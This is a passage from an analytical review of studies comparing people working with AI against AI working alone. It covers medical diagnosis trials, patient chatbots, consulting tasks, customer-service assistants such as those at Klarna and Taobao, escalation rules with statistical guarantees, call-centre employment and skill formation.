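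The benchmark tests whether models can predict these reactions. An agent that could tell when its user was about to reject something could ask first. Human Tool and the live assistants both need this ability. Hayati and colleagues scored the forecasts with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a category's cases that a model finds with the share of its predictions of that category that are correct. They averaged F1 over the three reactions so that a model can't do well by always predicting the most common one. Always answering "adopt" scores 0.27, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.39 and GPT-6 Astra 0.51. Because of cost, GPT-6 Astra was tested on only about half the cases. Gemini predicted adoption for 71% of the outputs that people went on to reject. Showing models more of the earlier work didn't reliably help.

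### The same model behind two interfaces

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CollabSkill*, come closer to separating the interface from the model. They paired 93 workers at random with one of five agents for 386 sessions on tasks from the workers' own fields. Since some people are simply better at using agents, they estimated the two contributions separately:

score = agent's skill + person's skill + noise

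If one worker does well with every agent, the method credits the worker. It can do this because most people worked with several agents.

When the agents worked alone, OpenAI's Codex did better than Anthropic's Claude Code. When they worked with people, Claude Code came first among the three terminal-based agents. Claude Cowork did better still, although it uses the same model as Claude Code and differs mainly in having a graphical interface for people who don't program. This is good evidence that an interface can hold people back, at least when accountants use a command line. It is weaker evidence on whether a good graphical interface could be much better.

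The scoring formula does not account for a person who works unusually well with one particular agent. The judges were two of the competing AI agents, Gemini CLI and Claude Code, though their scores agreed fairly well with official ones (a correlation of 0.72). But *RealCLI* (2026) reports a similar mismatch across 33 agent configurations, where strong results on a task did not imply good collaboration. Choosing an agent by its solo benchmark score is therefore risky if people will work with it.

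Workers with more practical experience of language models also had somewhat higher skill scores, while attitudes to AI mostly made no difference. After the sessions, the workers thought agents could handle more by themselves, but they didn't want to give up more of the work they found meaningful.

### Short sessions and old models

| Study | People | Time per task | Main models | Agent alone tested? |
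|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues, turn-taking test | 20 per task | Not fixed | GPT-4o | No |
| Tang and colleagues | 32 | 15 minutes | GPT-4o | No |
| Wang and colleagues | 48 | Not fixed | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 | Yes |
| Hayati and colleagues | 50 | About an hour | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | No |
| Shao and colleagues, agent ranking | 93 | Not fixed | GPT-5.2 Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes |

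GPT-4o is now far behind the best models, so the older results may not all apply to newer agents. A newer agent may no longer need people to find a file or read a scanned bill, but it still has to learn from them which hotel they would hate. The gains from learning people's preferences should therefore last longer than the gains from having people repair mistakes, though an agent with a long memory of its user would need to ask less often.

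The 15-minute sessions were too short for people to get bored enough to approve everything unread, or to learn the agent's habits, so the results could overstate or understate how well people supervise agents over longer periods. None of the experiments tested one person supervising a dozen agents for a month.

No study compared all three arrangements in dispute: the agent alone, a person with the usual interface, and the same person with a better one. Such a trial would also need independent judges and a record of everyone's time, because a 0.03 improvement in a travel plan isn't worth much if it takes an extra hour. *Scaling Collaborative Effort with Agents* (2026) proposes something close to this, measuring how an agent's usefulness grows as the user puts in more effort, but its evaluations rely on case studies and simulated users.

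### An escalation rule with a guarantee

Escalation changes which cases reach a person but not how that person works. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) adds a statistical guarantee to a threshold like the one in the medical audit study.

In their set-up, one model writes an answer and a second model, the verifier, scores it between 0 and 1 and gives feedback. If the score is too low, the first model tries again. A release rule consists of a threshold and a maximum number of rounds. The first answer to reach the threshold goes out without human review, and if none does in time, the task goes to an expert. The verifier can be wrong, so the organisation has to find out which rules are safe:

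1. It chooses the highest error rate it will accept among released answers, say 5%, and how sure it wants to be, say 90%.
2. It runs the models on pilot tasks, giving each task one of the candidate thresholds at random. Experts label every answer that passes as right or wrong, until they have labelled a number fixed in advance.
3. For each rule, it counts the answers the rule would have released and the errors among them. It then calculates how likely so few errors would be if the true error rate were 5%.
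4. It approves a rule if this probability is low enough. With only one candidate, the limit is 10%. With several, the limit is stricter, so that the chance of approving any unsafe rule stays at 10% or less.
5. It uses the approved rule that releases the most answers. If it can't approve any, experts handle everything.

Suppose a company wants an agent to assign invoices to accounts and considers a single rule. Its experts label 77 passing answers, which takes 150 pilot invoices, and find one error. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of at most one error would be

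0.95⁷⁷ + 77 × 0.05 × 0.95⁷⁶ ≈ 0.097

This probability is just under 10%, so the company approves the rule. Of the next 1,000 invoices, the agent should handle about 513 and the experts 487. With two errors, the probability would have been 25%, and every invoice would have gone to an expert, even though two errors in 77 is only 2.6%. With no errors, 45 labelled answers would have been enough.

The method guarantees, with at least 90% confidence, that no more than 5% of released answers will be wrong in the long run. For the 513 invoices, this allows about 26 mistakes on average. The guarantee assumes that future invoices resemble those in the pilot, that the experts label correctly and that neither model changes, so the company would have to run a new pilot after an update from the provider. Like StrongDM's satisfaction score, the guarantee treats all errors alike, so the company would need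 a separate rule for large sums.

Cho and Sun tested the method on 8,495 questions about financial reports, with a 5% limit and 30 candidate rules. The answers came from a benchmark and the researchers corrected the grading, so no working accountants were involved. With 1,000 labelled answers, the system released 2.5% of questions on average, because most pilots approved no rule. With 5,000, it released 24.2%, and about 1.2% of those answers were wrong. A simpler rule, which waited for five consecutive verifier scores of at least 0.95, released 76.9% but had an error rate of 5.7%.

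This guarantee takes a lot of expert time. If labelling an answer takes an expert as long as handling a question, 5,000 labels save time overall only after about 20,700 further questions (5,000 / 0.242). The labels take less extra time if the pilot uses real work that the experts would have had to do anyway. The number of labels needed depends heavily on how far the AI's error rate is below the limit. In a simulation, a margin of five percentage points required 600 labels and a margin of one point required 16,300. Cho and Sun prove that no cleverer choice of cases can avoid this steep increase. A better model can therefore save expert time even if it releases no more answers, because it takes fewer labels to show that it is safe.

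## Doctors, patients and consultants compared with the AI alone

Few experiments in which people share a task with an AI also test the AI alone. Medical researchers have done this several times, and the AI alone has usually scored higher than the people using it. These results are the strongest evidence for removing people from the process.

### Fifty doctors and GPT-4

In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six difficult cases (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). All the doctors could use their usual reference works, and half could also use GPT-4. The cases described real patients and had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training.

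For each case, the doctors named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. The graders did not know which doctors had used GPT-4. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for doctors without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The confidence interval for the difference between doctors with and without GPT-4 ran from −4 to 8 percentage points.

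That last figure comes from only 18 answers, three for each case. The researchers had refined their prompt over several attempts, while the doctors got no training. Of the 50 doctors, 29 had never used such a model or used one less than once a month. GPT-4's 92% is therefore the score a practised user gets by pasting in the whole case. Some of the gap between the model and the doctors may come from how the doctors worded their questions.

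*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the trial tested none of the proposed explanations, which include poor prompts, sticking to a first impression and dismissing correct suggestions that contradicted it.

### Changing how doctor and model work together

Several of the same researchers then tested a different way for doctors to work with the AI. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) set up a version of GPT-4 that assessed the case itself, compared its assessment with the doctor's, and summarized where the two agreed and disagreed, with comments on both. A facilitator showed all 70 doctors how to paste in the full case. One group saw the model's opinion first, while the other wrote down their own answers before seeing it and could then revise them.

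With the same cases and scoring as before, doctors who saw GPT-4's opinion first scored 85%, and those who saw it after giving their own answers scored 82%. The second group's initial answers, which served as the baseline, scored 75%. GPT-4 alone scored 87% in the detailed results, though the abstract gives 90%. Its lead over the doctors who used it was not statistically significant.

Among doctors who answered first, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Fourteen of these 43 doctors wrote nothing to the system beyond the required input, yet all 14 changed an answer, so a clear comparison of the two opinions was enough for them without conversation. The model's second opinion may not have been fully independent, though. It was instructed to assess the case before considering the doctor's answers, but judging from the transcripts, it probably didn't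 always do so.

*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5, on hard kidney cases. Most of the 97 participants were kidney specialists. Those in the AI group answered first, then saw a suggestion that GPT-5 had produced in advance and could revise their answers. The trial measured whether the right diagnosis was among participants' top three.

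The trials use different scales, but one can compare how much of the gap between unaided doctors and the model each way of working closed:

share of gap closed = (doctors with AI − doctors without) / (AI alone − doctors without)

| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Everett and colleagues, doctor first | 75% | 82% | 87% | 58% |
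| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87% | 83% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | 51% |

If GPT-4's score was 90%, the two middle shares fall to 47% and 67%. The improvement since the first trial isn't due only to the new way of working, because the later doctors also had more experience with AI. Still, the improvement is large given the same cases and the same family of model, and it is hard to explain if doctors can't use good advice. However, none of these arrangements did better than the model alone.

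The doctors in the kidney trial fell short of the AI alone almost entirely because they rejected right advice (under-reliance). They rarely accepted wrong advice (over-reliance). In 178 cases the doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right. The doctors corrected 85 of these answers and left 93 wrong. In another 69 cases the doctor's first answer was right and GPT-5's suggestion was wrong, and the doctors changed only 1 of these answers to a wrong one.

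These counts also suggest that a doctor who always knew whether to believe themselves or GPT-5 would have scored about 91%, compared with GPT-5's 77.1%. The 69 correct first answers were about a quarter of the total, so there were roughly 270 answers, and the doctor, GPT-5 or both were right in about nine out of ten. Replacing the doctors would lose the cases in which only they were right.

### What patients and models failed to tell each other

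In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 adults in Britain written scenarios in which they were the patient. Participants had to say what might be wrong and choose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups used an AI model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the fourth used whatever they would normally use, mostly an internet search.

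Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in at most 34.5%, compared with roughly 45% for people without a model, judging from the reported odds. The models' lead was much smaller in choosing the right course of action, which they did in 56.3% of cases, compared with at most 44.2% for the people using them. People without a model did about as well as those using one.

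Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations for the conditions the models mentioned. On average, 69% of conversations contained a relevant one. Of the 60-percentage-point drop from 94.9% to 34.5%, about 26 points therefore occurred before the model named a relevant condition, and about 34 occurred between the model's reply and the user's final answer.

In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message to the model left out some necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and got narrow answers.

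The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions people put in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is little better than picking from the model's list at random. The models' advice also varied. When two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

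Low interaction bandwidth seems to explain the first loss better than bad judgment does. Patients often don't know which symptoms matter, which is why doctors interview them, but the models mostly let users decide what to mention. The second loss is harder to classify. A person without medical training has little basis for choosing between two plausible conditions, but a model's answer could indicate which is more likely and which further symptom would distinguish them.

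A health service also couldn't get the 94.9% by removing the person, because the models achieved it with a complete description that doctors had written, and at home only the patient can supply one. All three models date from 2024 or earlier. Newer ones may ask better questions, but researchers will need real people to find out. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with simulated patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and their scores could not be used to tell which scenarios real people would find hard. The same doubt applies to the simulated users in studies of agents.

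### A grade of 4.35 with any model

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reports an experiment in which more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did office tasks such as choosing a steel supplier or planning a skincare company's response to a viral complaint. Each worked with one of 13 models, assigned at random, or with none. Other professionals with more than five years' experience in the field graded the results from 0 to 7. Participants earned $15 per task and another $15 for a grade of 5 or more.

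On tasks that needed no outside tools, people without AI averaged 3.52 and people with AI averaged 4.34. Merali also had the graders score answers that the models produced alone. The weaker models scored about 3.3 to 3.7, and the best averaged more than 6. Yet people with AI scored about 4.35 whichever model they used. Merali concludes that people improved weak drafts and made strong ones worse.

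The samples are modest, with 109 answers from 11 models working alone and 167 from people using AI. Still, chance is unlikely to explain the flat line. Training a model with ten times as much computing power raised its own grade by 0.51. For people using the model, the estimated effect was −0.03, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.33 to 0.27. In another of Merali's analyses, quality rises with the model's release date, but that analysis assigns the earliest date to people without AI, so it partly measures the benefit of having any AI at all.

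It is less clear that people spoiled good drafts. The participants wrote their own prompts in a chat window rather than starting from a finished draft whose grade the researchers knew, so someone with an excellent model may never have asked it for a complete answer and never had a good draft to spoil. Either way, the mistake cost them money, because anyone with one of the best models could usually have doubled their pay by pasting in its answer.

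Merali doesn't say whether the graders knew which answers came from a model alone, so their opinion of AI may have influenced the grades. A grader may also know less about a client than the consultant does. If the consultant deletes a recommendation because she remembers that the client tried it last year and lost money, the grader sees only a thinner report and marks it down. This can't explain Merali's result, because the companies were invented and the participants had no private knowledge of them. But it limits what the experiment shows about consulting, where firms pay experienced people partly for what they know about the client.

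### Averages over hundreds of experiments

Each of these trials could be an exception, so it helps to look at many at once. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment had measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. To combine measures as different as accuracy and writing quality, they expressed each difference in units of the spread between individual results:

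g = (average of the combination − average of the better one alone) / spread of individual results

The pooled value was −0.23, with a confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07. If results follow a bell curve, the average combination would rank at about the 41st percentile of results from people or AI alone, whichever did better. This comparison is slightly unfair to combinations, because a manager has to choose between people and AI before knowing which will do better. Compared with people alone, combinations did much better (g = 0.64).

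The average combines two opposite results. Where people were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone (0.46), but where the AI was better, adding people made the results worse (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for different tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. When identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. People who are good at a task are probably also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

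The kind of work also mattered. Combinations of people and AI did worse on decisions between fixed options (−0.27). On open-ended work such as writing, the estimate was positive (0.19) but could be due to chance. Most of the AI in these experiments was not generative, and people working with chatbots might do better.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find the studies, read them and extract the numbers. By October 2026 it covered 1,955 results from 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (effect size 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (−0.35). Without outlying experiments, the loss shrinks to −0.20. People checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage, so individual figures may contain errors, but the pattern matches the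 earlier one.

Only 171 of the 1,955 results come from experiments that also measured the AI alone, so the other 91% can't show whether the people helped the AI.

Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. As of 2024, only three experiments had used a division of labour fixed in advance, too few for a firm result. The advantage is statistically significant in the newer data, though Vaccaro and colleagues warn that these experiments may differ from the rest in other ways.

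Doctors can also improve AI drafts when the AI isn't clearly better to begin with. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* describes a study in which thirty healthcare professionals rated the medical validity of texts about end-of-life care in an intensive care unit. AI drafts revised by doctors received a rating of 4 or higher an estimated 85.4% of the time, compared with 64.6% for texts by doctors alone and 53.3% for texts by the AI alone. The study took place at a single hospital, but it is a counterexample to the idea that experts generally make AI drafts worse.

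### Poor judgment or the wrong kind of tool

One explanation for the losses is that people don't know when to defer to the AI. The kidney trial supports this, since the doctors were shown the right answer and rejected it about half the time.

In *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025), the economist David Autor and the Google executive James Manyika blame the tools. They distinguish automation tools, such as an automatic gearbox, which do a job without the user's expertise, from collaboration tools, such as a stethoscope, which are useful only to someone who supplies expertise. They argue that a tool built to automate a job it can't fully do also works badly as a collaboration tool, because it gives the expert a finished answer and no way to discuss it.

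Autor and Manyika's main example is CheXpert, an AI tool that reads chest X-rays. In a study by researchers at MIT, it did better than two thirds of radiologists, yet giving radiologists its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. The radiologists often overruled its confident predictions and followed its uncertain ones. Autor and Manyika accept that this was poor judgment about when to defer, but they think the deeper cause was the tool's design. CheXpert had no access to the medical histories and conversations that radiologists use to interpret a scan. When its prediction differed from hers, a radiologist could not ask why or point out what it had missed, so she could only choose between the two.

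Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers behind this work, has proposed letting the AI read the cases it is confident about, leaving the rest to radiologists, and showing them its advice only when they are unsure. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, AI advice helped most when the radiologist was uncertain and the AI was confident, and uncertain AI advice did harm. His proposal is a form of escalation, and it avoids the problem of judgment because radiologists would rarely have to choose between two opinions.

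Autor and Manyika give aviation's head-up display as a positive example. It projects speed, pitch and direction into the pilot's line of sight but doesn't fly the plane. Airlines have found that planes suffer fewer tail strikes and burst tyres when pilots land with these displays than when they use automatic landing. The pilot flies throughout, so there is no sudden handover if the display fails.

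The trials by Goh and Everett are the best support for this view in medicine, because a different way of working with the same kind of model produced much better results. The two explanations also overlap. How well a doctor judges when to defer depends partly on what the tool shows her, and a summary of the disagreement gives her more information than a bare answer. But in the 2024 meta-analysis, showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average. The 2026 update found that explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, which may reflect better explanations from newer models. A trial that gave the same doctors the same suggestions with and without a chance to question them would help separate the two overlapping explanations.

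So far, better tools have brought doctors close to the model's score but not past it. Autor and Manyika expected that AI would not be ready to take over whole expert jobs for most of the coming decade. After a year of rapid progress, that looks optimistic about how long experts will be needed. If a model has all the relevant information and is clearly better at the task, their argument gives little reason to keep a person in the decision. They say it would be ridiculous to collaborate with a gearbox. Whether this reasoning applies to doctors depends on how much of the relevant information the model has.

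### What a written case leaves out

Written test cases leave out much of a doctor's job. Goh and colleagues point out that clinicians had already selected and summarised the information in their cases, so the trial did not test how well anyone interviews a patient or collects data. It also left out local knowledge, such as how long a scan takes to arrange at a given clinic. They warn against using their result to justify AI diagnosis without a doctor's oversight. In the kidney trial, each case contained curated information about a single diagnosis, whereas real records are scattered and full of irrelevant detail.

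Participants in the Oxford trial failed largely at getting the relevant facts out of the patient and getting the conclusion back to them, steps that a written case skips. A model's score on written cases is therefore a fair estimate of how it would do after a good doctor has taken the history. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 studies of language models in medicine, in which the models did better than people in only 33% of direct comparisons. The models did better less often as the tasks got more realistic and the clinicians more experienced.

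*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on 260 spoken consultations in which thirteen Spanish family doctors interviewed simulated patients, who answered questions but volunteered nothing. In some consultations, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses and further questions to ask. The right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. Consultations with the assistant took 10.7% longer. The gain in accuracy would probably be smaller in an ordinary clinic, because the cases were deliberately hard and the doctors without the assistant had no reference works. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

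The trial measures over-reliance unusually well because the assistant also ran during the other consultations, where the doctors couldn't see it. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw the suggestion gave a matching diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who didn't. The assistant may therefore have misled doctors in about 17 of every 100 such consultations, though there were so few of them that the difference could be due to chance.

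## Customer service with AI assistance and with AI replacement

Most of the medical trials used written or acted cases, but in customer service, companies have used AI with real customers for years. Some have it advise the employee who is chatting with the customer, while others let it answer the customer by itself. Economists have closely studied AI that advises employees, but most figures on AI that answers by itself come from the companies that chose it.

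### An assistant for 5,000 support workers

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023; journal version 2025) studied 5,172 people who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. Most of them worked in the Philippines, and the customers were small American businesses with questions about payroll, taxes or passwords. An AI assistant, an early product based on OpenAI's GPT models, monitored each chat and suggested replies and technical documents. Its makers had trained it on data from past chats, which marked the chats of the best performers. Employees could send, edit or ignore its suggestions.

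The company introduced the assistant gradually, mostly between autumn 2020 and early 2021, because only two people could run the training sessions and the budget limited the number of users. Colleagues on the same team therefore got it at different times, so the economists could compare those who had it with those still waiting, much as Chen and Stratton did with firms. Managers picked who went first, which could distort the comparison, but a small pilot with randomly chosen users gave similar results.

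With the assistant, staff resolved 15% more issues per hour, about 2.3 instead of 2.0. The average chat fell from 43 minutes to about 39, and staff handled more chats at once. They still resolved about 82% of issues, and customers were about as satisfied as before.

Nearly all of the gain went to weaker and newer staff. The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more issues per hour, while the most skilled fifth resolved no more than before. Staff with the assistant did as well after two months in the job as staff without it did after more than six. Among the best performers, resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that the suggestions distract these people, or lead them to send an adequate reply when they would have written a better one. Weaker replies from them could eventually make the assistant worse too, because it learns from their chats.

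New staff might just have been copying the assistant's answers, so the economists looked at how fast they worked during outages. People who had used the assistant for only a month were hardly faster than before they got it. After three months, they were faster even without suggestions, but only if they had followed the suggestions closely while the system worked. This is encouraging evidence of learning, but it is not conclusive because outages were rare and the estimates are noisy.

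Customers also wrote in a friendlier tone, and the share of chats in which they asked for a manager fell by about a quarter, from roughly 6%. Fewer newer employees quit, which matters in an industry where an estimated 60% of staff leave each year. However, the company may have given the assistant to people it expected to stay.

The economists estimate that the company could have answered the same questions with 12% fewer working hours. This saving is modest for a manager who hopes to remove the staff altogether. But the study didn't test the AI alone, so it can't show what the company would have gained or lost by removing them.

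### Faster chats, same unsolved problems

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial that shows more clearly what such an assistant leaves unchanged. In early 2024, Alibaba gave an assistant to a randomly chosen half of 5,940 new support employees at Taobao, a shopping site it owns. The assistant suggested what the customer's problem was and what to do about it. Alibaba employs two of the six researchers.

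Access to the assistant shortened the time needed to identify the problem by 7.9%, but shortened the whole chat by only 1.1%. Customers' ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. These averages include many chats in which nobody used the assistant. Ni and colleagues estimate that actually using it had effects about four times as large.

The assistant made no measurable difference to how often customers came back. After 38% of chats, the customer returned with the same problem within three days. Ni and colleagues attribute this to the company's rules, which let staff offer only the same refunds and exchanges as before. Staff still refused customers whose cases fell outside those rules, though slightly sooner.

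The best-rated fifth of the staff got worse here as well. Their ratings fell by 0.28 points and their repeat contacts rose by 0.9 percentage points, apparently because they spent longer in other chats while the customer waited. Since this happened at two companies with different assistants, it would be sensible to let the best employees switch the assistant off.

### Klarna's claims and its return to hiring

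The Swedish payments company Klarna (2024) announced in February that an AI assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million chats in its first month, two thirds of the total. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time employees and would add $40 million to the company's profit that year. It also reported that customers were as satisfied as with human agents, made 25% fewer repeat inquiries, and finished in under 2 minutes instead of 11.

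These are all the company's own figures, and they compare different months and probably different questions. The assistant had not put 700 people out of work, and TechRadar explains that the number is unrelated to the 700 employees Klarna laid off in 2022. The company saved mainly on future staff, and Fortune (2024) reported that it had fundamentally changed its hiring, to the disadvantage of everyone but engineers. Customers could still choose a live employee, according to Direct Selling News.

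If 700 people share 2.3 million chats in a month of 160 working hours, each handles about 20 an hour, or one every three minutes. Yet customers had previously needed 11 minutes. The employees may have handled several chats at once, as Taobao's do, or the 11 minutes may have included waiting. Or the AI may have taken mostly short, easy questions, in which case comparing 2 minutes with 11 overstates its advantage.

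Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, changed course in mid-2025. According to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*, he said that people would serve VIP customers while AI handled the easy questions. The company tested a staffing model in which people, some recruited from its own customers, log in when it needs them. International Business Times UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (2026) lists Klarna among the firms that are rehiring because AI fell short of their expectations.

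Klarna's reversal was less complete than this suggests. Sacra also reports that by early 2026 Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 full-time employees, up from 700. The company brought people back for some customers, but the AI kept handling the easy chats and took on more of them.

Klarna was still automating in late 2026. On November 17 it gave a small group of users a new assistant for shopping, returns and bookings, according to EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group of Early Users*. On the same day, Klarna (2026) reported third-quarter revenue of $1.0 billion, up 12% from a year earlier, and a net loss of $65 million. These figures are of little use for judging its customer service, because a lender's results depend far more on how much people borrow and repay.

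### Ford and TP

Ford is the other company that International Business Times UK names as rehiring. It had used AI in quality control, so its experience may not apply to customer service. But in both, the harm from a mistake appears later and somewhere else. A missed fault can lead to a recall, and a customer who gets a bad answer can switch to another company.

TP, a global call centre operator, is still moving towards automation. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, an analysis by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, reports that TP aims to save €150 to €170 million a year through AI and other cost cuts. These savings are only planned, and some would not come from AI, so TP may still reverse its move towards automation.

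One likely difference is who bears the losses from bad answers. Ford and Klarna bear their own, but TP answers questions on behalf of other companies, so a customer who gives up is mainly the client's loss. If the client pays for each contact, TP earns money when the customer has to come back. This is a guess from three cases, but it resembles the online shop that drops code review because its customers bear most of the damage.

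### When a cheaper chat costs more

In an invented example, a chat with an employee costs a company $3 and a chat with an AI costs 20 cents. After talking to an employee, 38% of customers have to come back, as at Taobao. Each failed chat also costs the company $5 on average in lost business and complaints. If every new attempt has the same chance of failing, then

cost per solved problem = (cost of a chat + repeat rate × loss per failed chat) / (1 − repeat rate)

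The table shows the AI with two different repeat rates. The lower one applies Klarna's claimed 25% reduction to Taobao's 38%.

| Who answers | Cost per chat | Repeat rate | Cost per solved problem, chats only | Cost per solved problem, with losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | $3.00 | 38% | $4.84 | $7.90 |
| AI, more repeats | $0.20 | 60% | $0.50 | $8.00 |
| AI, fewer repeats | $0.20 | 28.5% | $0.28 | $2.27 |

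At a 60% repeat rate, the AI's chats cost a fifteenth as much as the employee's, but each solved problem costs slightly more. At 28.5%, the AI is much cheaper per solved problem. A manager who looks only at time or cost per chat sees the same excellent result in both cases. The extra chats add little to the cost at these prices. If they were the only cost of failure, the AI would still be cheaper even if 95% of its chats failed. As with the rule for code review, the conclusion depends on how much a failure costs.

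Repeat contacts can mislead too, because customers who give up don't come back either. Klarna's 25% drop could mean that its assistant solved more problems or that more people lost patience with it. The company could find out by asking a random sample of customers a week later whether their problem was solved.

Hard cases distort the comparison in another way. Suppose that 67 of every 100 questions take an employee 5 minutes and the other 33 take 23 minutes, for an average of about 11. An AI that answers all the easy ones handles about two thirds of the questions but less than a third of the work. The employees' average jumps to 23 minutes, so they look slow even though they work as they did before. Someone who relied on that average might conclude that the remaining employees should be replaced too.

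Some of these hard cases need a person with the authority to make an exception. On Taobao, a chatbot answers first, choosing from a fixed set of actions, and customers it can't help can reach an employee in the same window. The site still had about 38,000 official support employees in early 2024. An escalation rule can send employees the cases that the AI is likely to get wrong. Klarna's plan instead reserves human support for VIPs, so a premium member with a simple question could reach a person more easily than an ordinary customer with a missing payment.

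### Fewer call centre jobs, but more in the Philippines

Employment in customer support has fallen slowly, though it should be collapsing if AI could already replace most support staff at no loss. In October 2026, Revelio Labs found that the number of call centre workers worldwide was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment had fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row, most steeply in the latest. Before that, it had not fallen year on year since 2009.

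The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, but that doesn't prove chatbots caused it. Comparing jobs within middle-income countries gives more persuasive evidence. Call centre jobs there used to grow in step with other office jobs, but since ChatGPT launched they have stalled or declined while other office jobs have kept growing.

The Philippines seems to be an exception. Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them* reports that the country's call centre sector employed 2 million people in 2025, nearly double the 2016 figure. That is average growth of 7% to 8% a year. *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the industry was still growing in August 2026.

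The two records are compatible if companies in rich countries are cutting support staff at home and moving some of the work abroad. The economist Emma Harrington suggests that AI makes it easier to trade labour across borders by removing language barriers (Fortune, 2026). The study of the software company partly supports this, because the assistant improved its staff's written English, most of all in the Philippines. The sociologist Benjamin Shestakofsky instead thinks call centres survive because AI still can't do some of the work, and if he is right, the growth will last only until the models improve.

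People who leave the industry rarely move up. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, only 10.8% of those who changed jobs moved into technical support, customer success or software and data work, where median pay was 7% to 13% higher. Half ended up in other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

New workers have the most at stake in the choice between assistance and replacement. At the software company, the assistant helped them most, but an AI that answers the easy questions by itself takes the work they would have started on. American payroll records fit this pattern. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to other workers, mainly where AI automates tasks instead of assisting with them. Employment of experienced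 workers remained stable.

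## Learning and keeping skills when the AI does the work

Young people who do find a job in an occupation exposed to AI still have to become good at it, and that may be harder if an AI does the tasks their seniors practised on. Support staff at the American software company learned faster with an AI assistant, but they still answered every customer themselves. Several experiments have tested what people learn when they can hand the task itself to an AI.

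### Fifty-two programmers and a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. None had used it before. Half, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that saw their code and would write the whole solution on request. The other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, then took a quiz without AI on finding errors, reading code and explaining the concepts.

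According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%. The paper reports a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. If AI made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance in about one in a hundred such experiments. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. During the tasks, programmers without AI had run into a median of three errors, many of them caused by misunderstanding Trio, compared with a median of one in the AI group.

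The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some people in that group spent up to 11 minutes writing questions. The comparison slightly understates how much AI helped, because four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with it finished.

Saving two minutes doesn't justify losing that much understanding, but the participants had little reason to care about Trio. They earned a flat $150, were told to work as fast as they could, and took the quiz straight afterwards. An employee who will use a library for years has more reason to learn it and many more chances to do so.

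### Handing over the task or asking about it

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups by how they had used the assistant.

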